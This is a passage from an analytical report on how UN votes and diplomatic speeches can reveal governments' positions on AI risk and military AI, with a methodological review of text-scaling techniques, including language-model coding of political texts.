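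On military AI, yes votes in committee fell from 165 to 163 between 2024 and 2025, while yes votes in the plenary rose from 159 to 167, even though the United States switched from yes to no in 2025. The 2024 plenary vote took place on Christmas Eve, in the rushed session that Heraty and Kilby described. Only 166 states voted, compared with 177 a year later.

Between the 2024 and 2025 plenary votes, the number of yes votes and their share of all votes cast moved in opposite directions in both series. On autonomous weapons, the number fell by two while the share rose from 90.2% to 92.7%. On military AI, the number rose by eight while the share fell from 95.8% to 94.4%. Shares are the better measure because they leave out states that didn't vote, but those states are disproportionately poor ones with small missions, so a share partly reflects which states were able to attend. Following named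 states from one year to the next is safer.

### States that changed their votes

The UN press release *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* names the eight states that withheld support from the military AI text in committee in 2024. North Korea and Russia voted no, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) names the states that withheld support in the plenary a year later. North Korea and Russia voted no again, joined by Burundi, Israel and the United States. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained again, as did Argentina. Ethiopia and Syria are no longer named, so they either voted yes or didn't vote.

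The same three states, Burundi, Israel and the United States, also voted against the autonomous weapons resolution in 2025. They joined Belarus, North Korea and Russia, which had been the only states to vote against it in the 2024 plenary. Abstentions fell from 15 in 2024 to 7 in 2025. Even if all three new opponents had abstained in 2024, at least five other states that abstained that year must have voted yes or not voted in 2025. India voted against the first resolution in 2023 but neither opposed the 2025 resolution nor abstained.

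A few states became less supportive of the AI texts and a few became more supportive, while well over 150 did not change their positions. The reasons for most of the changes are hard to find. Burundi voted against all three military texts in 2025 and does not appear among the states that explained their votes on the two repeated ones, so analysts have almost no evidence of its reasons.

### Whether the repeated texts can serve as bridges

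A resolution can link one year's votes to the next on a common scale only if its wording stays nearly the same. Part of the autonomous weapons text meets this condition. According to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, the 2024 resolution expressed concern about an arms race, worsening conflicts and humanitarian crises, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of such weapons to non-state groups. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) quotes a passage from the 2025 resolution that lists the same dangers in almost the same words.

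The demands changed, however. In 2023 the sponsors mainly got the subject onto the following year's agenda. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports that the second resolution mandated talks in New York, open to all states for the first time. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin describe these talks in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* as an expansion of the discussions in Geneva. The 2025 resolution called on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to work towards completing the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations".

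The 2025 resolution was more demanding than the 2024 one, so a state can vote the same way on both even if its position has changed. A state that abstained twice may have become more favourable to regulation, but a researcher who treats the resolutions as identical will record no change. A state that switched to no may have turned against the whole effort, or it may have accepted talks but rejected a treaty.

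The military AI text changed in a similar way. In both 2024 and 2025 the Assembly encouraged states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI from humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives. In 2024 it also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, quotes a new paragraph from 2025 that convened "informal exchanges" in Geneva and asked the office for a factual summary. Governments met on 15–17 June 2026, the first meeting of its kind under UN auspices according to Klare (2026), *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Three days of informal talks is a small added demand, but it would have been enough to lose the support of a government that wanted no UN process at all.

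Votes on single paragraphs are easier to compare across years than votes on whole resolutions. The First Committee took 13 separate votes on paragraphs of the military AI text in 2024, according to that year's edition of the tally by Reaching Critical Will, and 14 in 2025. A researcher could compare each state's votes in the two years on the paragraphs whose wording stayed the same. The necessary roll calls are public. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) lists the states behind every vote of that session, including votes on paragraphs.

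Fewer states take part in votes on single paragraphs than in votes on whole resolutions. In 2025, 157 states took part in the committee vote on the paragraph that set up the Geneva exchanges (148 for, 3 against and 6 abstaining), compared with at least 173 in the vote on the whole resolution. Five states opposed the whole resolution and three opposed the paragraph. The other two may not have taken part in the paragraph vote, so the totals don't establish that they supported the meeting.

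### Human control of nuclear weapons

The 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command systems was the closest to a direct vote on human control. *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reproduces its main demand, that humans keep control and oversight of the systems used to command nuclear weapons, including those that contain AI. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted no, and 44 states abstained.

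France, Britain and the United States voted against a demand for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, although they had already promised to maintain it in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A measure based on this vote alone would place France and Britain among the governments least worried about handing nuclear decisions to machines, despite that promise.

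The rest of the sentence probably explains why. The demand applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", which places it within the campaign for nuclear disarmament that these governments have resisted for decades. At the same session, the Assembly voted on the treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, and 119 states supported it while 57 voted no or abstained. On AI in nuclear command, 118 supported the text and 53 voted no or abstained. The totals don't prove that the same states lined up both times, and many that voted no on the ban only abstained on AI. But an analyst could probably have predicted most of the AI vote from each government's position on nuclear disarmament, without knowing that government's view of AI.

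### Consensus on the scientific panel, and then a vote

The three texts that passed without a vote were the broadest. The American resolution of March 2024 promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that would also help sustainable development. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 120 other states backed it. The Morning Star gives the number as 123, including China. China then led its own text on helping countries build AI capacity, which the Assembly adopted that July.

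The only record of each government's position on these texts is whether it sponsored them. Sponsorship suggests that the two leading AI powers could agree on general language in 2024, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous either thought AI was. A government could sponsor a text containing the word "safe" whether it saw AI mainly as a tool for development or feared losing control of it.

In August 2025 the Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, again without a vote. In February 2026 it voted 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to appoint the panel's members. The United States voted no and objected to the UN taking on such a role. Ukraine abstained because one of the proposed experts was Russian.

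Under Häge and Hug's rule, which treats consensus as a yes from everyone, the United States supported the panel in August and opposed it in February, with the same administration in office. Fear of standing alone is a poor explanation for its silence in August, because at the same meeting it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations press account. It may have considered the panel harmless until the names appeared, or it may have hardened its line on the UN and AI by February. In either case, counting its silence as support would have been misleading.

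Ukraine's abstention is easier to interpret. Ukraine objected to a person because of that person's country, so it would be a mistake to code the abstention as half-hearted support for scientific assessment of AI.

Turnout was also unusually low, with only 121 of the 193 members voting. Comparing the 117 votes in favour with the 167 for the military AI resolution ten weeks earlier would therefore give the misleading impression that 50 states had turned against international work on AI over the winter.

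### The Russian draft of November 2026

In late November 2026 the Second Committee, on economics and development, approved a Russian draft on the governance of AI by 79 votes to 57, by far the most evenly divided AI vote on record. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea as co-sponsors and reports that the draft leaves out military uses.

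The number of abstentions is uncertain. Kommersant gives 42, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's own press release, gives 47. The higher figure fits better with attendance that day. It implies that 183 states voted, rather than 178, and the same report has 184 states voting on a trade text and 183 on one about sand and dust storms. The 47 could still be a mix-up with the trade vote, which had the same number of abstentions. The 79 to 57 result is only a committee count. Kommersant expected the plenary to consider the draft in December, and no plenary result was public by 5 December.

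The draft's content looks mild. It would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI, and it would address support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, both of which the Assembly had created by consensus fifteen months earlier. By Kommersant's account, it also calls for respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The American resolution of 2024 contained a very similar commitment covering the design, development, deployment and use of AI. Most of the 57 opponents would presumably have supported the human rights sentence if the Assembly had voted on it alone.

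The opponents mostly gave procedural reasons. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United Kingdom argued that the vote itself proved the text lacked consensus. If all 27 EU members voted no, these statements were made on behalf of 31 of the 57 opponents. Mexico shared part of the concern but voted yes, and asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Russia replied that its draft created no duplicate processes.

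Zambia abstained over funding, pointing out that nobody had secured the money for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue. The same complaint about unequal access might well have led a similar government to vote yes.

Some of the reasons did concern AI policy itself. The United States objected that the draft favoured certain technologies and approaches over others. Cuba supported it, saying that developing countries need a real part in creating AI and setting its rules. These are preferences about who should build and regulate AI. In the published accounts, neither side's explanations include a judgement of how dangerous AI is.

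No Western delegation is reported to have objected to the draft because it came from Russia, but the sponsor probably mattered. The EU had spoken favourably of the panel in August 2025, when others had led the negotiations. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, accused Western states of hiding their real position behind various tricks, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, a government could raise procedural objections either to avoid supporting a text sponsored by Russia and North Korea or because it was really worried about duplicated work. The only way to tell these motives apart is to look at how governments treated a similar text from a different sponsor. The closest case is the consensus of August 2025, which suggests that the sponsor mattered, although that text could not have duplicated the work of the panel and the dialogue because they did not yet exist.

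### The change in the American vote

The United States voted for the military AI resolution in 2024, under President Biden, and against it in 2025, under President Trump. Klare quotes the delegation as saying that the resolution risked starting down the path to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". The delegation was objecting to the UN control that a three-day meeting might lead to. A government could hold this view whether it thought military AI extremely dangerous or thought the dangers exaggerated.

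The new administration's votes also changed on subjects other than AI, so its AI votes probably don't reflect a change of mind about AI alone. In 2024 the Assembly adopted a text on preventing an arms race in outer space without a vote. In 2025 the United States asked for a vote, and only it and Israel voted no. A text on respecting environmental standards in disarmament agreements also passed without a vote in 2024. In 2025 the United States requested a vote on that too, and it passed with 178 in favour and 1 against. In October 2026, according to *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), a report on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the United States cast the only vote against a small-arms resolution that 178 states supported and that had passed by consensus every year from 2022 to 2025.

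The pattern extends to economic subjects. A roll-call list from the UN General Assembly (2025) shows that only the United States and Argentina voted against a text on information technology for development. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reports that the United States voted against several of those drafts in the same week as the vote on the Russian text. When the committee approved its text on sand and dust storms, the United States was one of three states to vote against it, objecting that the text referred to meetings held in Tehran, so its vote is not evidence of what it believes about dust storms.

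Because the United States was turning against UN texts in general, it would probably have voted against the resolution on military AI whatever its officials thought of AI. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that half of all governments with this attitude to the UN are worried about military AI, and that 90% of the worried ones and 95% of the others would vote against such a resolution. A no vote would then raise the probability that a government is unworried only from 50% to about 51%.

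Argentina's change has a similar explanation. It switched to abstaining on military AI in 2025 without a change of government. According to an automatically generated transcript on the site UN Transcripts, its delegate told the Second Committee that year that Argentina dissociated itself from every paragraph that conflicted with its foreign policy.

The American switch also produces an odd result in any similarity measure. In 2024 the United States voted yes on military AI and Russia voted no, which gave them the lowest possible S-score (complete disagreement). In 2025 both voted no on all three military texts, which gave them the highest. In 2026 they took opposite sides on the Russian draft, and the score fell back to the lowest. Russia's aims seem to have changed less than the score did. It opposed both series on military AI, then left military uses out of its own draft while asking for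 a larger UN role in civilian AI. After its switch, the United States opposed the UN's role in both. The two governments voted together in 2025 because their objections happened to overlap on weapons.

### How much the votes reveal about beliefs

When a country's vote changes after a change of government, whether that counts as a change of belief depends partly on what the researcher wants to know. If the officials who took office in 2025 were less worried about AI than their predecessors, the American government's belief changed, although no individual had to change their mind. That counts as a change for a researcher predicting policy, but not for one studying whether evidence about AI is persuading governments, because an election decided on other issues would have the same effect. The votes don't establish that the new officials were less worried, though, because their opposition to UN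 texts is enough to explain how they voted.

Syria's delegation abstained on military AI in committee before its government fell in December 2024, and Syria was no longer among the abstainers in 2025. The new government sought better relations with the West, so it had strong reasons to vote with the majority on almost anything. The change therefore isn't clearly the reverse of the American case.

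Better evidence of changing beliefs would come from a government that changed its vote on identically worded AI paragraphs while staying in office and voting as before on other subjects. India may be a candidate because it moved away from opposition on autonomous weapons under the same prime minister. But the text changed too, so a researcher would have to compare India's explanations of vote across the years.

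The votes that most people would choose to study, those on military AI and autonomous weapons, are the least useful for ordering states. A simple measure of how far a vote divides states is the share that voted yes multiplied by the share that did not, which has a maximum of 0.25. It is 0.05 for the 2025 plenary vote on military AI, 0.07 for autonomous weapons, 0.21 for AI in nuclear command and 0.25 for the Russian draft. An ideal-point model that used only AI votes would therefore order states mostly by the last two votes. Its "AI scale" would largely separate nuclear-armed states and their allies from supporters of disarmament, and governments willing to support a Russian text from those that were not.

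The lopsided votes give some information about the beliefs of nearly all governments as a group. More than 160 governments accepted resolutions that describe autonomous weapons as a possible cause of arms races, miscalculation and escalation, and they did so again after the sponsors had asked for more. They probably find these dangers at least plausible, since they could easily have abstained. But supporting the resolutions had few consequences for them, and the dangers described come from machines that people choose to build and deploy as weapons. The voting record up to November 2026 contains almost no evidence about whether governments expect an advanced AI system to escape the control of the people who made it.

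## How positions are read from diplomatic texts

A government that votes on AI three times in a year may speak about it dozens of times, and it gives reasons for its positions in those speeches. Few people can read several years of speeches from 193 governments and apply the same standard throughout, so researchers use text scaling, which places documents or speakers on a numerical scale based on the words they use.

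The methods range from counting words to asking a language model what a sentence means, and they share two weaknesses. A government that mentions AI risk only to dismiss it can appear worried, because the results can reflect how much it talks about the subject rather than its position. Two governments can also appear to hold similar positions because their texts share diplomatic conventions, such as thanking the chair and quoting the UN Charter.

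### Keyword counts and hand coding

A keyword count measures how often the terms on a list occur per thousand words of a text. If "loss of control" occurs three times in a 1,500-word speech, the rate is two per thousand. The researcher assumes only that the terms refer to the right subject, but even that assumption fails for "human control", which has another meaning in debates on weapons.

Gurciullo and Mikhaylov (2017), in *Detecting Policy Preferences and Dynamics in the UN General Debate*, used a more flexible version of keyword counting that measures how close the language of each year's speeches is to a few key terms. Their index for Islamic terrorism jumped in 2001, and their index for nuclear weapons fell abruptly after Gorbachev came to power. These are sensible measures of salience, but they don't show what governments wanted to do about either issue. A count gives the same score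 to "we fear that AI will escape human control" and "nobody should fear that AI will escape human control". It also misses a government that describes the same danger as "machines that nobody can switch off".

In hand coding, trained readers assign each sentence to a category in a written codebook. The best-known project of this kind covers the election manifestos of political parties. According to Golub and Padó (2026), in *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling*, it has collected more than 3,200 manifestos. Researchers calculate a manifesto's left–right position from the number of right-wing sentences (R), left-wing sentences (L) and others (O):

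position = (R − L) / (R + L + O)

Someone studying AI could let R stand for sentences in favour of international limits on AI and L for sentences against them. Readers who code each sentence can recognise irony, negation and conditions, so their codes are usually better than word counts. But because the formula divides R minus L by the total number of sentences, it can still mix up how much a speaker discusses limits with how strongly the speaker favours them. A speech with 10 sentences for limits, none against and 90 on other subjects scores 0.10. A speech with 40 for, 30 against and 30 on other subjects also scores 0.10, although its speaker spends most of the speech on limits and is torn about them.

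Leaving O out of the denominator separates the two speeches, which then score 1.00 and 0.14. The researcher can report the share of sentences about limits separately, as a measure of salience. But a speech with only one relevant sentence will always score 1 or −1.

### Wordscores

Hand coding is slow, so political scientists looked for ways to estimate positions from word frequencies alone. Michael Laver, Kenneth Benoit and John Garry published one such method, Wordscores, in 2003. The researcher chooses "reference texts" whose positions are already known and gives each a score. The program calculates a score for every word from how often it occurs in each reference text, and scores a new text by averaging the scores of its words.

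Baturo and colleagues applied Wordscores to the General Debate of 2014. They set the American speech at +1 and the Russian speech at −1. Suppose, using invented frequencies, that "sovereignty" made up one word in a thousand of the American speech and three in a thousand of the Russian one. The word's score would be (1 × 1 + 3 × −1) / 4, or −0.5, and each use of it would move another country's speech towards the Russian end of the scale.

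The scale therefore measures how much a speech resembles one reference text rather than the other. Any difference between the two reference texts affects the result, including the events each speaker happened to mention and the drafters' habits. Many words are about equally common in both and score near zero, which pulls all the other countries' scores toward the middle. Researchers usually stretch the scores afterwards, which places some countries beyond the reference texts.

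For AI, the measured positions would depend largely on the choice of reference texts. If American speeches changed as much between 2024 and 2025 as the American vote on military AI did, using each year's American speech as the anchor would produce two different scales. Other countries could then appear to change position even if their own speeches stayed the same.

### Wordfish

Wordfish, which Jonathan Slapin and Sven-Oliver Proksch published in 2008, needs no reference texts. It takes in a table of how often each speaker uses each word, and assumes that the number of times speaker i uses word j follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts:

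y_ij ~ Poisson(λ_ij), where λ_ij = exp(α_i + ψ_j + β_j θ_i)

Here λ is the expected count, α adjusts for the length of the speech, ψ adjusts for how common the word is in general, and θ is the speaker's position. β measures how sharply the word divides speakers along the scale, like a resolution's discrimination in the voting model. For example, if β is 0.5 and a speaker at position 0 would be expected to use a word four times, a speaker at 1 would be expected to use it 4 × exp(0.5) times, or about 6.6, and a speaker at −1 about 2.4 times. The computer searches for the values that best fit the whole table.

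The researcher doesn't specify what the scale should measure, so the program finds whatever difference in vocabulary is largest. In General Debate speeches, that could easily be subject matter, with island states that talk about rising seas at one end and states at war at the other. A researcher could mistake the result for a scale of concern about AI.

Keeping only the passages about AI would help but would leave very little text. The average General Debate speech shrank from about 8,200 words in 1970 to about 1,450 in 2014, according to Baturo and colleagues. Three sentences on AI might contain 80 words, far too few for a stable estimate. Wordfish also treats each word as separate evidence, so a sentence that two governments copied from an old resolution counts as twenty or thirty independent signs that they agree.

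Baturo and colleagues used a related technique, correspondence analysis, which can find several scales at once. They tested whether these scales helped explain which countries signed agreements with the United States not to surrender US citizens to the International Criminal Court. Only the third of the three scales they included had a statistically significant effect. Countries that spoke more about security and terrorism were more likely to sign. The scale apparently measured emphasis on a subject, which helped predict a decision in this case. They cite the scholar Will Lowe's view that positions estimated this way summarise how much a speaker emphasises one topic relative to others.

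Inferring positions from what a text emphasises is a reasonable way to study party competition, because parties often compete by emphasising different subjects. It works less well for AI risk, because a government may emphasise safety when it is worried, when it is hosting a safety summit, or when it wants money for a safety institute.

### Embeddings

Word counts treat synonyms as unrelated. Pomeroy, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2018), in *Disunited Nations?*, imagine three states. The first says "nuclear weapons are bad", the second says "atom bombs are terrible", and the third says "atom bombs are good". The first two agree but share only one word out of four, while the second and third disagree but share three. A program that compares word counts would therefore place the second state closer to the third than to the first.

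Embeddings are meant to solve this problem. A program reads a large body of text and gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that appear around it, so that "atomic" and "nuclear" get similar numbers. Pomeroy and colleagues treated these numbers as coordinates and compared speeches by how far the words of one would have to move to become the words of the other.

The approach handles synonyms well but opposites less well. "Good" and "terrible" appear in similar contexts, and Pomeroy and colleagues note that antonyms tend to cluster just as synonyms do. Two speeches that take opposite sides on a subject may therefore look similar. Gurciullo and Mikhaylov say that their embedding-based similarity measure reflects both a speech's topics and its style.

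Researchers can give a scale a direction by choosing "seed words" for each end and scoring other words by how close they are to these. The choice of seeds can reverse the result. Parschan (2026), in *Making Political Text Scaling Comparable*, applied one such method, latent semantic scaling, to German party manifestos. The AfD, a right-wing party, came out on the far right when the seeds were the German words for "left" and "right", but on the far left with a different list of seeds, although the texts and the program were the same.

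Using "safety" and "innovation" as opposite seed words in a study of AI would assume that governments see the two as opposed, which is what the study is supposed to find out. Many governments say they want both and often mention them in the same sentence.

### Asking a language model

Large language models can take account of negation and context, so a researcher can ask one what position a sentence takes. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) split a document into sentences and gave the model one at a time. They asked for a score from 0 to 100, described each end of the scale, and told the model to answer "NA" if the sentence was unrelated to the subject. The document's position is the average of the numerical scores.

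Suppose that 0 means complete opposition to international limits on AI and 100 means complete support, and that a short speech consists of three sentences:

- "My delegation thanks the Secretary-General for the report." The model answers NA.
- "States should agree on binding limits for the most capable AI systems." The model answers 90.
- "Such limits must not hold back developing countries." The model answers 40.

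The speech scores (90 + 40) / 2, or 65. If the model had given the courtesy a neutral 50 instead of NA, the score would have been 60, and a more polite delegation would have looked more moderate. The NA rule removes some of this effect of diplomatic style.

Repetition still affects the score. If the speaker demanded binding limits eleven times instead of once, the score would rise to about 86, though the policy would be the same. A speech with one relevant sentence can also have the same score as a speech with fifty, so researchers should publish the number of scored sentences along with the average.

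Splitting a text also removes context. Without the sentence before it, a reader can't tell what "That would be a grave mistake" refers to. Le Mens and Gallego nevertheless found that scoring party manifestos sentence by sentence worked better than scoring each one whole, though it made little difference for senators' tweets. They make no general recommendation.

The wording of the scale matters more for AI than for left and right, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about left and right. For example, "Advanced AI could escape human control" expresses a belief, but a model might score it at 80 on a scale of support for international limits because people who hold that belief often favour limits. The researcher would then mix a belief with a preference without noticing. Asking separate questions about beliefs and preferences would avoid this, with NA as the correct answer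 when a sentence doesn't express the one being asked about.

### How accurate the scores are

Le Mens and Gallego tested the method on tweets by members of the US Congress, the positions of senators, British manifestos, and speeches in the European Parliament in ten languages. The best models' scores correlated above .90 with human coding or, for the senators, with voting records. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores line up perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) On single tweets, the best models were about as accurate as the average of four human coders. Scoring 900 tweets cost $1.50 with GPT-4, while the human ratings cost £1,626.

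*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, October 2026) repeated the manifesto and speech tests with newer models. One of these, JEV, is a commercial system that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Its test was slightly different because it had to choose among nine worded levels. The table gives each model's correlation with the human scores, including GPT-4o's from the original study.

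| Model | Manifestos, economic policy | Manifestos, social policy | European Parliament speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (original study) | .98 | .94 | .93 |
| GPT-6 Luna | .977 | .952 | .947 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | .974 | .940 | .905 |
| JEV | .97 | .92 | .81 |

The method works on these texts and does not depend on one company's model. Qwen3.8-27B has publicly available weights, so other researchers can keep the same version and rerun a study years later.

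Positions are likely to be harder to read from diplomatic texts than from the manifestos or parliamentary speeches. The manifestos came from three British parties that disagree openly, and a correlation across 18 of them depends heavily on telling Labour from the Conservatives. The parliamentary speeches are more like diplomatic texts, but there were only 36, all about one proposal on coal subsidies that each speaker then voted for or against. In the General Debate, speakers choose their own subjects and often avoid taking a side.

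High correlations can also hide errors that matter for studying convergence. Suppose a model moves every score halfway towards 50. Two governments that should be at 20 and 80 would appear at 35 and 65, so the gap between them would be halved, but the correlation with the true scores would still be perfect. Golub and Padó found errors of this kind in models they trained on hand-coded manifestos. The predicted positions were usually on the correct side of the scale but too close to the middle.

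Accuracy also varies with the task. Golub and Padó's best trained model had a rank correlation of .88 with the hand-coded left–right scores of 147 recent manifestos, compared with .67 for a small language model without special training. They also cite results from Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2026). *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* tests language models as an alternative to human experts, and its correlations with scores from the same manifesto project were .57 for taxes and spending and .68 for social policy. Some of the disagreement between model and hand-coded scores may reflect errors in the hand coding.

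Models can label texts badly when given only a short instruction. In another of their replications, Denney and DiGiuseppe asked models to label 322 BBC news articles as being about conflict or not, without defining conflict. Qwen3.8-27B found only 6 of the 53 articles that human coders had labelled as conflict, and GPT-6 Luna had a lower overall score than Qwen3.8-27B. "AI risk" is at least as vague a category as "conflict", so a researcher who gives a model only that phrase should expect unreliable labels.

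### How much depends on the settings

Researchers make many choices when they scale texts, such as which rare words to drop, which model to use and how to phrase the question. Parschan ran 17 scaling methods with many combinations of settings on manifestos, speeches and tweets from Germany and the United States. The roughly 4,600 successful runs produced about 4.25 million position estimates.

Parschan first removed differences due to the country, the party and the type of text. He then calculated how much of the remaining variation came from settings that moved all the parties in the same direction:

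ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

τ² is the variance between combinations of settings and σ² is everything left over. For 13 of the 17 methods, ρ was below .10. It was zero for Wordfish and .09 for asking and averaging. Where settings did matter, most of the effect came from the choice of language model, the seed words or the number of topics.

This is only partly reassuring, because ρ counts only shifts that the parties share. If one setting puts party A to the left of party B and another puts it to the right, the difference goes into σ² and makes the method look less sensitive to settings. Whole scales can also flip. Among the methods with ρ near zero, between 19% and 53% of the runs put left-wing parties at the right-hand end. A researcher can easily correct this for German parties, but on a new scale of views about AI it may be unclear which end is which. A method can also be insensitive to its settings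 because it consistently measures the wrong thing.

Language models also tend to bunch their scores on a few values. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, found this when they had several models score texts from 1 to 9. One model gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. Different models' scores bunched on different values and often agreed only moderately with one another. On scales from 0 to 100, scores cluster on multiples of 5 and 10. If a government's speeches became slightly more worried each year, its scores might therefore stay the same for three years and then jump.

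One remedy is to average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If the probabilities are 10% for 5, 60% for 6 and 30% for 7, the score is 0.5 + 3.6 + 2.1, or 6.2, instead of 6. In Licht and colleagues' tests, this worked better than taking the model's single answer. It helps less when a model usually puts nearly all the probability on one answer. When Denney and DiGiuseppe asked models which of two European parties was further right, 74% of GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were below .01 or above .99, compared with 16% of Qwen3.8-27B's.

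Another remedy is to show the model pairs of texts, ask which text in each pair is more extreme, and build a scale from the answers. This also beat single scores, but it takes about twenty times as many questions, according to Denney and DiGiuseppe. A researcher with some hand-coded data can instead train a small model. Licht and colleagues found that 1,000 labelled pairs could be enough for such a model to match or beat much larger models that had only received instructions. Labelling 1,000 pairs is realistic for a few thousand UN statements on AI.

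### Comparing speeches with votes

Speeches can reveal disagreements that votes do not. Pomeroy and colleagues give the example of Greece and Turkey in 1974, when Turkey invaded Cyprus. The two countries' ideal points, estimated from UN votes, were 0.68 and 0.42, the closest of any pair of NATO members that year. In the General Debate, the Greek speaker accused Turkish forces of bombing hospitals and schools, and the Turkish speaker accused a foreign power of staging a coup to annex the island. India and Pakistan likewise had nearly identical ideal points in 1999 (−0.797 and −0.739), the year they fought a war in Kargil.

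The votes accurately measured countries' positions on the general voting scale, but that scale had little to do with Cyprus or Kashmir. The speeches are also hard for automated methods to interpret. A human reader sees the hostility between Greece and Turkey at once, but both speeches used many of the same words about Cyprus, the coup and the island's communities, so a program that compared their vocabulary could easily have rated them as similar.

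Pomeroy and colleagues tested whether speeches add information to votes by predicting armed conflicts between states from 1970 to 2000. They grouped states by the similarity of their votes, their speeches, or both, and used each grouping in a model that predicted the following year's conflicts. On a measure of accuracy summed over the years, votes scored 0.959, speeches 0.081 and the combination 1.156. Speeches alone therefore predicted conflict very poorly, but adding them to votes improved the predictions. Pomeroy and colleagues note that all these values are low and that conflict remains hard to predict.

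Gurciullo and Mikhaylov measured how similar each country's speech was to the American speech and compared this with how often the country voted with the United States. In most years from 1970 to 2014, the correlation was close to zero. They conclude that different factors drive speeches and votes. That may be true, but their measure of similarity mixes topic with style, so the result could also mean that the measure does not capture agreement.

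Yoel and Revolinsky (2026), in *Introducing the United States Secretary of State (USSOS) Speech Dataset*, collected about 17,700 public remarks by American secretaries of state from 1997 to 2026. A language model coded the stance of the remarks towards each country they mentioned as −1, 0 or +1. It coded sentiment separately, because a sentence condemning a warlord for blocking aid is negative in tone but supportive of the people who need the aid. Stance towards a country correlated strongly with that country's closeness to the United States in UN voting, with a pooled correlation of .82.

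Coding stance towards a named target probably explains much of the improvement over general similarity. But a good part of the correlation may come from friendships and rivalries that hardly change. A secretary of state who praises Britain and condemns Iran every year will produce a high correlation, because Britain consistently votes more like the United States than Iran does. To show that the measure can track change, researchers would have to test whether a shift in stance towards a country goes with a shift in voting. The dataset also covers only what one government says about others, so researchers cannot use it to measure the others' own views.

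Yoel and Revolinsky's results on foreign aid show why salience and position need separate measures. Republican and Democratic secretaries did not differ significantly in how much they talked about aid, so a keyword count would have missed the difference in their positions. The share of positive remarks minus the share of negative ones was about 9.5 percentage points lower for Republicans.

### Operational code analysis

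Most text scaling is used to estimate preferences or positions, while operational code analysis is used to study individual leaders' beliefs about politics. Nathan Leites developed the idea in the early 1950s in studies of the Soviet leadership, and Alexander George turned it into a set of ten questions in 1969. Five are about how a leader sees the political world, for example whether it is friendly or hostile and how much anyone can control events. The other five are about how the leader thinks goals should be pursued.

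Later researchers automated the method by analysing verbs. For each sentence, a program records whether the speaker is describing an action by their own side or by others, and whether the action is cooperative (such as promising or rewarding) or hostile (such as threatening or punishing). Suppose a president describes 40 actions by others, of which 10 are cooperative and 30 hostile. The score for the nature of the political world is (10 − 30) / 40, or −0.5, on a scale from −1 for entirely hostile to 1 for entirely friendly. If the president also describes 60 actions by their own side, the score for belief in one's own control over events is 60 / (60 + 40), or 0.6.

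These scores measure a leader's general outlook, not how likely the leader thinks AI is to escape human control. A leader who finds other states hostile may have no view about AI. A researcher could adapt the method by recording what a leader describes AI systems as doing, and whether the same sentences describe people as able to stop them. This would come closer to measuring beliefs about control than most measures do, but it would need its own validation, since "AI threatens jobs" and "AI threatens to escape our control" use the same verb for different risks.

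A more basic objection is that leaders seldom write their own speeches. Baturo and colleagues report that members of the Russian leadership knew the content of their country's 2015 General Debate speech weeks in advance. An institution produces a text of that kind, and its verbs may reflect a speechwriter's habits. Defenders of the method can answer that leaders choose their speechwriters and approve the drafts. The objection also matters less for studying governments than for studying one person's psychology, because a speech written by the foreign ministry is still evidence of what the ministry was willing to say.

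A change of speaker can look like a change of belief. If a president speaks one year and a foreign minister the next, they may use different verbs because they differ in rank. From 1994 to 2014, heads of state or government gave 44% of the speeches in the UN General Debate. Vice-presidents, deputy prime ministers and foreign ministers gave 49%, and UN representatives gave most of the rest.

Audiences are a harder problem because speakers try to influence whoever is listening. Baturo and colleagues cite a memo from Tony Blair to George W. Bush that praised Bush's 2002 General Debate speech on Iraq for putting them on "exactly the right strategy". The speech's hostile description of Iraq was partly meant to build support for an invasion. Researchers can compare prepared speeches with unscripted interviews, and speeches to foreign audiences with speeches at home. A leader who calls AI dangerous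 in all of these settings is more likely to believe it, though a disciplined politician can repeat the same line everywhere.

### Bias in language-model coders

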